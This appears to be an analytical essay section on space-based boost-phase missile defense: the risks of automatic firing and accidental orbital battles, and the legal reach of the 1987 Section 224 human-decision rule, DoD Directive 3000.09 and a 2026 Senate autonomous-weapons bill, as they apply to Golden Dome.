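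This fear makes more sense if the defense has only been switched on than if it has started firing. A country planning to use its interceptors against retaliation would save them for that, so firing at nothing would look more like a malfunction. The general's own satellites would also show no American launches, unless they registered sunlight as missiles. But he might not reason this carefully with ten minutes to decide. After the alarms of June 1980, reporters asked a Pentagon official whether Soviet officers might react to the American alert and start a chain reaction. He replied, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do," but could give no assurance.

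### Two automatic defenses

The danger grows if both countries have weapons in orbit, because an interceptor that can hit a booster can also hit a satellite. A satellite is in some ways the easier target, since its path is predictable. The US Navy needed only a few days to reprogram the interceptor it fired at a satellite in 2008, as Todd Harrison told the American Physical Society.

Suppose an American defense activates by mistake and its interceptors ignite above Russia, near Russian satellites that carry their own interceptors. The Russian computers cannot determine at first whether the American interceptors are heading for a booster or for the satellites, and they have even less time than a boost-phase commander. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that requiring a human decision could cause worse problems for a satellite's self-defense than for the boost phase, because the attacking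 weapon may be within lethal range very soon. If the Russian satellites defend themselves automatically, they destroy American satellites. The American computers then detect real losses, and their own self-defense rule may trigger a counterattack. The two systems could fight a small battle in orbit before anyone on either side had launched a missile or made a decision.

A battle of this kind could spread to the nuclear forces because they also depend on satellites. Fetter (1988), in *Protecting Our Military Space Systems*, lists missile warning and communication with the nuclear forces among the ways satellites support deterrence. A commander who loses these functions in a crisis may believe that an attack has begun and that he will soon be unable to respond. For this reason, Bethe, Garwin and colleagues (1984), in *Space-based Ballistic Missile Defense*, expected weapons in orbit to force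 critical decisions "at a tempo ill suited to the speed of human judgment."

Bethe and colleagues were writing about deliberate attacks on warning satellites, which are a bigger threat than stray shots. Many of these satellites fly at about 36,000 kilometers, and an interceptor leaving low orbit at 5 kilometers per second would need more than an hour to reach them. An accidental battle would mostly destroy objects in low orbits, including the other side's interceptors and tracking satellites. Those losses would be serious, but the high satellites would still work, and both governments would have some chance to find out what happened.

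Nobody has ever operated two such defenses at once, so these scenarios concern systems that do not exist. Harrison thought that other countries should not worry about American missile defenses attacking their satellites, since the debris would hurt the United States more than anyone. His argument is persuasive for a planned attack but does not apply to an accidental one, because no one would have considered the debris before firing. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, has raised the related problem that if several countries had interceptors in orbit, an ordinary change of orbit could look like the start of an attack.

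### The case for firing anyway

Supporters of automatic or delegated firing reply that firing a non-nuclear interceptor on a false alarm kills nobody, while holding fire during a real attack could lead to millions of deaths. The contrast with nuclear retaliation is fair. *Launch on Warning* (Burr 2001) recounts that in July 1960 National Security Council planners judged it essential not to act on a false warning by launching missiles that could not be recalled. The owner of a non-nuclear interceptor can accept much weaker evidence. Too much caution is also dangerous. Brown told Carter in 1980 that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms lead people to ignore a real one.

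The reply can be put as a calculation. It is better to fire whenever the chance that the attack is real exceeds

cost of a false shot ÷ (cost of a false shot + loss prevented by a real one)

Count the damage of a full nuclear attack as 1, and suppose that the boost-phase layer would prevent 0.3 of it. The threshold then depends on what a mistake would do:

| Mistake | Assumed cost | Fire if the chance of a real attack exceeds |
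|---|---|---|
| A shot at nothing in peacetime | 0.0001 | 0.03% |
| A destroyed rocket in peacetime | 0.01 | 3% |
| A false activation in a crisis | 0.1 | 25% |

The last two estimates of harm assume a 1% and a 10% chance that the mistake leads to nuclear war. With these estimates, and the 0.5% chance of a real attack from the earlier example of an alarm in an ordinary week, the officer should fire after all if he is sure that a mistaken shot would hit nothing, and hold fire if it might destroy a test missile or a satellite launcher. The supporters are therefore right about phantom attacks in calm times. But an officer would not need to fire if he knew the attack was a phantom, and if he doesn't know, he must allow for the possibility that the shot would hit a real rocket.

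In a crisis, the result supports the critics less than one might expect. The alarm in the earlier example was 91% likely to be real, or 51% if false alarms became ten times as common, and both figures are above the 25% threshold for firing. The critics' case depends on the belief that the other side would probably answer a mistake with nuclear weapons. If the chance of that were 50% instead of 10%, the threshold would rise to about 63%, and the officer should hold fire at 51%. Nobody knows the true chance of a nuclear response, but it would certainly be higher if the other side also had an automatic defense, which is a good reason to judge the two systems together.

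### What safeguards cost in time

The American warning system relied on satellites that detect a missile's heat and radars that then detect the missile itself, so that a false alarm from one could be checked against the other. This works well for a decision about retaliation but not for a boost-phase defense, because the boosters burn out before the radars can confirm an attack. Ground radars cannot detect ICBM warheads until they have climbed above the curve of the Earth, as PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains, and Hart and Goldwater put that several minutes after the satellites' report.

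Checking a warning against a second satellite that watches from another direction adds almost no delay. The Soviet Union apparently began doing this in 1984, using a satellite over the Atlantic to view the American missile fields from a different angle, so that sunlight could not dazzle both satellites at once. The angle matters more than the number of satellites. Chatham House reports that Petrov checked other satellites of the same system in 1983 and found that their readings agreed with the first. Adding infrared sensors also cannot show that a real missile is only on a test flight.

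Waiting for one more sweep of the sensors is simple, but launching the interceptor from the earlier examples at 68 seconds instead of 58 reduces the area it can reach by about 8% against an SS-18 and 16% against an MX-type missile.

Computers can compare the satellites' raw data with the processed attack report in well under a second. This comparison would have caught the errors of 1979 and 1980. After June 1980, the duty officer at the Strategic Air Command had orders to make it himself under most conditions before alerting the bombers. NORAD also changed its line-check message so that it no longer looked like an attack report, and built a separate center for testing software. None of these changes would delay the response to a launch. But if activation requires the comparison, a broken line between the satellites and the computers could keep the defense off during a real attack.

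Announcing launches in advance can help prevent a false activation. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to announce launches of ICBMs and submarine-launched ballistic missiles at least a day ahead, and a computer could instantly check a new launch against the list. But an attacker could announce a test and launch an attack instead, so a careful designer would exempt only one missile from one site for each notice. The notice also has to reach the people on watch. In January 1995, a Norwegian research rocket alarmed Russian radar crews even though Norway had announced the launch and Russia's relations with the West were friendly.

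A self-destruct command is the only safeguard that gives the commander more time. If the interceptors fly for two minutes and he can destroy them or steer them away until just before they hit, he has almost 150 seconds to decide instead of 28. Bombers had the same advantage over missiles in 1960 because commanders could recall them. In 1979 the officers' first doubts would have come soon enough to stop the interceptors, but their final verdict would have come too late, so the commander would have to be willing to abort on doubt alone. He would also need a reliable radio link to every interceptor, and an enemy who learned the code could use it to destroy the defense during an attack. Even if the command worked, the other side would already have seen the interceptors ignite above its territory and might respond before they destroyed themselves.

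## What Congress objected to and the rule it wrote

Congress took up the danger of automatic firing soon after SDI began. In April 1984, thirteen months after Reagan's speech, two Democrats on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Paul Tsongas of Massachusetts and Joseph Biden of Delaware, questioned three officials about computers deciding to fire in the President's place. They were George Keyworth, the President's science adviser; General Abrahamson; and Robert Cooper, who ran the Pentagon's advanced research agency. This Cooper is not the cadet who wrote about release authority a year later.

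Any answer an official in that position gave raised a problem. If he said the President would decide, he had to explain how that was possible in about a minute. Saying that a computer might decide meant admitting that the weapon could open fire above the Soviet Union without anyone's consent. The most realistic answer was probably that a general would decide, but that conceded that the President would not, which was half of what worried the senators.

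Critics outside Congress mostly objected to automatic activation rather than delegated authority. The Christian Science Monitor reported that some feared a defense "without the overriding guidance of human reason." Letting a general on watch decide whether to fire would have at least partly satisfied them.

### The defense bill of 1987

By 1987 Congress was used to attaching conditions to SDI. A 1985 law barred deploying any SDI system until the President made a formal certification and Congress then specifically authorized the money.

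In September 1987, during the Senate's debate on the defense authorization bill for the next two fiscal years, Senator Bennett Johnston of Louisiana proposed cutting SDI's authorization for 1988 to $3.7 billion. On September 22, the Senate tied 50–50 on a motion to kill his amendment (Voteview 1987). Vice President George Bush broke the tie in SDI's favor.

The requirement for a human decision attracted far less attention. The Christian Science Monitor called it a "little-noticed amendment." Congressional aides called it the PTL amendment, for "people that launch," presumably joking about the television ministry with the same initials, whose scandals were in the news that year.

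Senator Bumpers probably sponsored the amendment, although the evidence is circumstantial. The *Space Policy* entry in the Congressional Record's index lists a letter from him and one from Abrahamson on the same page of the proceedings for September 18, just after the start of that day's Senate remarks on SDI. Abrahamson's is very likely the letter in which he pledged that a human would make the final engagement decision. If so, he wrote it at least eleven weeks before the amendment became law, while the Senate could still have changed or dropped it. By telling Bumpers that the Pentagon could accept the amendment, he gave SDI's supporters little reason to oppose it.

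On the same day, the secretary of defense approved moving SDI's first phase into "demonstration and validation," the stage in which the Pentagon tests whether the parts of a system are feasible. The Congressional Research Service's *Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI)* (1988) lists six such parts, including the system for battle management, command, control and communications. So the rule came as the command system it was meant to govern was entering development. Reagan signed the bill on December 4, 1987.

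### Who may not build what

Section 224 bars federal agencies from helping to develop any command system that would let a boost-phase or post-boost missile defense open fire without a decision by a person with suitable authority. The U.S. Code's *Weapons development and procurement schedules* (2010) prints the one-sentence provision in full in its notes.

The ban applies to every "agency of the Federal Government," so it covers the Energy Department as well as the Pentagon. The Energy Department managed part of SDI, and Brilliant Pebbles came from one of its laboratories. The President is not an agency in the usual legal sense, so he could still call for an automatic defense, but no agency could lawfully build it. The ban does not stop private companies from spending their own money on one. Ford Aerospace, which was paying for its own prototype command center, could have tested an automatic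 version there, though an agency that lent it data or test time might have broken the law.

Agencies may not "plan for, fund, or otherwise support" the development of such a system. The rule therefore applies from the planning stage, when the choice costs least, before anyone has decided how many satellites to buy.

The rule probably allows a study comparing officers with software that works alone, although "plan for", read literally, might forbid it. A simulator cannot fire a weapon, and an agency can study an automatic system without planning to develop one.

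Congress restricted only the development of a defense, not how commanders use it. The restriction still largely controls use, because agencies may not develop a system that "would permit" firing without a human decision, whatever its users intend. An automatic mode therefore breaks the rule even if everyone promises to leave it off. An inspector can check compliance without predicting anyone's behavior, by looking for a path through the software that leads from detection to firing without a human decision.

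The false alarms of June 1980 suggest that he could miss one. A 46-cent component turned NORAD's routine line checks into reports of an attack, and a similar fault might produce a signal that the interceptors would accept as an activation order. The defense would then fire without a human decision, although nobody had designed it to. Because no engineer can rule out every fault, lawyers could argue over whether such a design "permits" automatic firing. Engineers should at least ensure that no single component can produce a valid order.

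The rule covers the boost and post-boost phases, when the orbiting layer of SDI's first phase was supposed to attack. It does not cover the ground-based layer, which would have attacked warheads in midcourse. An agency may therefore develop an automatic midcourse defense, though it has less reason to build one because officers have minutes to decide.

Self-defense in orbit is a more worrying gap, because a satellite that shoots at an approaching antisatellite weapon is not defending against a ballistic missile in the usual sense. Two countries' satellites could therefore start the accidental battle described earlier without any American agency violating Section 224.

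### The first shot and the ones that follow

Congress required a human decision only to "initiate the directing of damaging or lethal fire." After that, the rule allows the computers to choose targets, assign interceptors, assess the results and fire again. Abrahamson had pledged the same arrangement, which probably explains why he did not object.

The word "initiate" doesn't make clear how long an officer's decision to activate the defense remains in effect. Suppose an officer activates it against 200 missiles, the battle ends in five minutes, and another rocket rises six hours later. If nobody has switched the defense off, it can fire at that rocket without a new decision. A critic would say that the late shot starts a new battle and needs a new decision, while a defender would say that the officer had already initiated the firing. Because Congress set no time limit, a cautious designer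 would make the activation order expire.

The rule restricts only "damaging or lethal" fire, so before the first shot, satellites may detect, track and aim without anyone's approval, and a laser may light up a booster at low power.

An interceptor is harder to classify, because it does no damage until it arrives. Suppose computers launched interceptors automatically, but each was built to miss unless an officer sent a confirming signal before impact. This design would probably still violate the rule, because Congress wrote about directing the fire, and an interceptor on its way to a booster already has a target. A Pentagon lawyer could reasonably argue that the design complies, since it would destroy nothing without a human decision.

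### What counts as an affirmative decision

An "affirmative" decision requires someone to act, which rules out Cadet Cooper's scheme of automatic release unless a watch officer vetoed it. Congress thereby accepted that the defense would stay off if the radio link broke.

Congress required an affirmative human decision but set no minimum time for making it and no standard of evidence. An officer who pressed the button two seconds after the alarm, without reading the screen, would meet the requirement. SDIO could therefore comply by allowing the 28 seconds it had already planned, or only three seconds.

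The greatest uncertainty is when the decision must be made, because Section 224 does not mention timing. There are good reasons to think Congress meant a decision made after the missiles have launched. If a defense fires under a year-old order once a computer has counted launches, it is hard to call that firing "by affirmative human decision." Abrahamson's letter to Bumpers also put the decision after launch. But a lawyer arguing the opposite might fairly reply that Congress could have written "after launch" and did not.

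### How far down the authority can go

Congress required the decision to come from "an appropriate level of authority" and left the executive branch to work out what level was appropriate. It could have named the President or set a minimum rank, as Eisenhower did when he delegated nuclear authority. By doing neither, it gave up on half of what the senators had asked about in 1984.

Congress had a practical reason to be vague. A rule requiring the President to make the decision to fire would have left the boost-phase layer nearly useless against solid-fuel missiles, and SDI's supporters would probably have opposed it as strongly as they opposed the budget cut.

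The phrase still has some meaning. The Pentagon would find it hard to defend leaving the decision to a lieutenant alone at a console, and easy to defend leaving it to a four-star commander. The colonel on watch is the difficult case, because Section 224 gives no test for whether he ranks high enough.

### Four designs under the rule

The timing of the decision largely determines whether a design complies:

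| Design | When a person decides | Under Section 224 |
|---|---|---|
| One activation order after launch | During the attack | Allowed |
| Commander with delegated authority | During the attack | Allowed, if his level is "appropriate" |
| Standing automatic order | Months or years earlier | Probably forbidden |
| Defense switched to automatic in a crisis | Hours or days earlier | Open to dispute |

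Abrahamson described the first design. In the second, the President delegates the authority in advance, but the commander still has to look at the screen and decide to fire.

Section 224 would forbid almost nothing if the President could satisfy it by signing a standing order, such as the rule that releases the interceptors on the fourth launch, because people write the rules for every automatic weapon and switch it on. Courts generally avoid readings that leave a law with no effect. Supporters of such an order can point out that the President is human, that he acted affirmatively in signing it, and that nobody has more authority.

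The same objection applies to the crisis switch, but less strongly, because the officer who turns it on at least knows about the crisis. The law must also allow some decisions made before a particular launch, since an officer who activates the defense against the first missiles has in effect approved shots at others still in their silos. A ten-minute activation is surely legal and a year-long one is effectively a standing order, but a two-day activation could be judged either way.

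This uncertainty is a bigger problem for designers than for commanders. If leaving the defense on automatic for two weeks is illegal, agencies are also barred from building a system that permits it, even if every commander intends to use automatic mode for only ten minutes. The safest solution is a timer the crew cannot override.

### Whether Section 224 is still law

Section 224 of *Public Law 100-180* (U.S. Congress, 1987) still appears to be in force. Congress gave it no end date, although it set end dates for other parts of the act. A ban on one kind of antisatellite test expired on October 1, 1988, and the act required reports on the SDI program only in 1988 and 1989.

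Later Congresses revised or repealed many of the provisions around Section 224. In 1993 Congress rewrote Section 223, which restricted transfers of missile defense technology to the Soviet Union, so that it applied to Russia and the other successor states. Section 224 needed no update because its text names neither the Soviet Union nor SDI. In February 1996 Congress repealed the 1985 limit on deployment and a similar limit from 1987. In December 2024 it repealed a group of missile defense provisions dating from 2002 to 2015.

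A June 2026 text of the U.S. Code's *Weapon systems for which procurement funding requested in budget* still lists Section 224 and shows no repeal, and it includes repeals made as recently as the defense act for fiscal year 2026. Congress has repealed two other missile defense provisions numbered 224, from the acts of 1989 and 2002, so someone searching carelessly could conclude that this rule was repealed.

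The 2010 edition of the Code printed the whole sentence in a note. The 2026 note summarizes it, leaves out "plan for" and says that Congress "prohibited" such systems. An editor's summary cannot change a statute, so the 1987 wording remains the law until Congress repeals it, though the past tense might lead a reader to think the ban has ended.

The rule may have survived because Congress wanted to keep it or because nobody remembered it. Obeying it has required no sacrifice so far, since the United States has never deployed a boost-phase defense in orbit.

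Enforcement of Section 224 is weak. The section carries no penalty of its own, and Congress did not ask the Pentagon to report on its compliance. The annual SDI reports had to state whether the program complied with arms control agreements, but they did not have to cover human decisions. Elsewhere in the act, Congress did address the danger of a crisis by ordering a study that was to cover how stable a crisis would be while both superpowers were building nationwide defenses. A private citizen would probably struggle to get a court to hear a complaint about Section 224, so enforcement is left to Congress, which can question officials and withhold money.

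### How the rule applies to Golden Dome

In 2017, Congress returned to boost-phase defense and directed the Missile Defense Agency, subject to funding, to develop a layer of space-based interceptors "capable of providing boost-phase defense" as early as practicable. It asked for a test bed to evaluate designs "from target detection to intercept," but did not mention who would give the order to fire. Courts are reluctant to conclude that a later law has repealed an earlier one without saying so when an agency can obey both, and the Missile Defense Agency can obey both by building interceptors that fire only when ordered to.

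A lawyer for Golden Dome could try other arguments that the rule does not apply. One is that the heading in the Code, "SDI Architecture To Require Human Decision Making," suggests a rule for a program that ended in 1993. This would probably fail, because a heading rarely overrides the text beneath it, and the text covers any "strategic defense" against "ballistic missile threats." A somewhat better argument relies on the word "strategic." The 2017 layer was to be "regionally focused," and a defense against one region's short-range missiles might not count as strategic. That argument would not cover interceptors meant to stop ICBMs aimed at American cities.

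Section 224 therefore very probably applies to Golden Dome's boost-phase layer and limits General Guetlein's plan to let operators choose any degree of automation. If "fully automated" means that computers run the defense after an officer has activated it, the setting is legal. If it means that the interceptors may fire on a new launch by themselves, the setting is equivalent to the crisis switch, and the Pentagon cannot legally develop it unless choosing the setting counts as deciding to fire. The same setting would be legal for midcourse interceptors and for defenses against drones and cruise missiles, which are not ballistic. A program that uses one control for all its layers would therefore have to block the highest setting for the boost-phase layer.

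Lisa Porter, a former defense official, called for fully autonomous battle management. If she meant to include the decision to fire during the boost phase, Congress would have to change the law first.

### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon also has a general policy, Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces start using them.

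The directive and Section 224 both depend on the word "appropriate," which describes who decides in Section 224 and how much judgment people exercise in the directive. The directive does not require anyone to approve a shot, or even to activate the weapon after an attack has begun. A boost-phase defense under a standing order could in principle pass the review if the officials thought that writing the order had involved enough judgment, but Section 224 would probably still forbid it.

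Unlike Section 224, the directive requires officials to review a particular design and sign off on it. But the directive is only a policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress.

### The Senate bill of June 2026

On June 8, 2026, Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced a bill that would put much of this policy into law. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated," can identify, select or engage targets without further human intervention. A boost-phase defense with a single activation order would meet this definition, even with an officer standing by to switch it off. Most of the bill's requirements apply only to weapons that use artificial intelligence to recommend or engage targets, but Guetlein has said he wants Golden Dome to use it that way.

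The bill is much more specific than Section 224 about who is responsible. For each engagement "or class of engagements," the Pentagon would have to identify a designated commander, meaning the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command over the weapon. That officer "shall exercise ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force." For a boost-phase defense, the designated commander would probably be a four-star officer.

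The bill's effect depends on what "exercise" means. If the commander has to decide personally, the colonel on duty could not fire in a surprise attack. If the commander can exercise control by writing instructions beforehand, the bill would allow the kind of delegation that Section 224 already allows. The phrase "class of engagements" favors the second reading, since it lets one officer be accountable for a whole battle.

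The bill would also require designers to build in limits on the targets, area and time an activation covers, and the weapon could not widen these limits by itself. The time limit, which is the main thing missing from Section 224, would prevent an activation order from staying open indefinitely. The system would have to record its targeting data, its decision logic and its operators' actions, so that investigators could later determine whether a person had really made the decision.

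Another requirement concerns unmanned platforms that lose contact with their operators, as orbiting interceptors might under jamming. It bars them from attacking anything a person has not already selected, but that person may select a general class of targets. If an officer had ordered the interceptors to attack ICBMs from certain missile fields, they could therefore still do so after losing contact. For the same reason, losing contact would not stop interceptors he had activated by mistake.

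The bill's main requirements, including those on human control and advance review, might never apply to a boost-phase defense. The bill exempts systems used only against incoming missiles and similar weapons from them if there is too little time for a person to authorize each engagement and death or serious injury is not a reasonably foreseeable result.

Whether the first condition is met depends on the attack. An officer might have time to approve a shot at one slow-burning missile, but not at each of 1,400. The same interceptors could therefore be exempt in one attack and not in the other, but their designers would have to know years earlier which requirements to meet.

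The second condition is harder to satisfy, because a booster hit early may come down on land. The condition covers harm "to any person," regardless of nationality, so on a plain reading a boost-phase defense would probably not qualify for the exemption, even though it has less time to act than almost any other defense. The Pentagon could argue that the attacker is to blame, or that most of the ground under the flight path is nearly empty, but the condition applies regardless of fault, and people on the ground could still foreseeably die. A lawyer could also question whether a missile still rising over its own country is "incoming."

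Even an exempt system would have to go through the bill's tests. These "may" include checking whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject the computer's recommendations. This check would be close to the trial SDIO never reported, but the word "may" would let the Pentagon decline to run it.

A separate ban comes closer to what Tsongas and Biden asked about in 1984. Under it, the Pentagon could not use artificial intelligence to remove a human from the chain of decisions "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President." The ban might protect the flow of warnings to the White House, but it would not return to the President a decision he had already delegated to a general. A defense that qualified for the exemption would also be exempt from this ban.

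The Senate referred the bill to its Armed Services Committee. If Congress passed it as introduced, Section 224 would remain in force, so even an exempt boost-phase defense would need a person to order the first shot.
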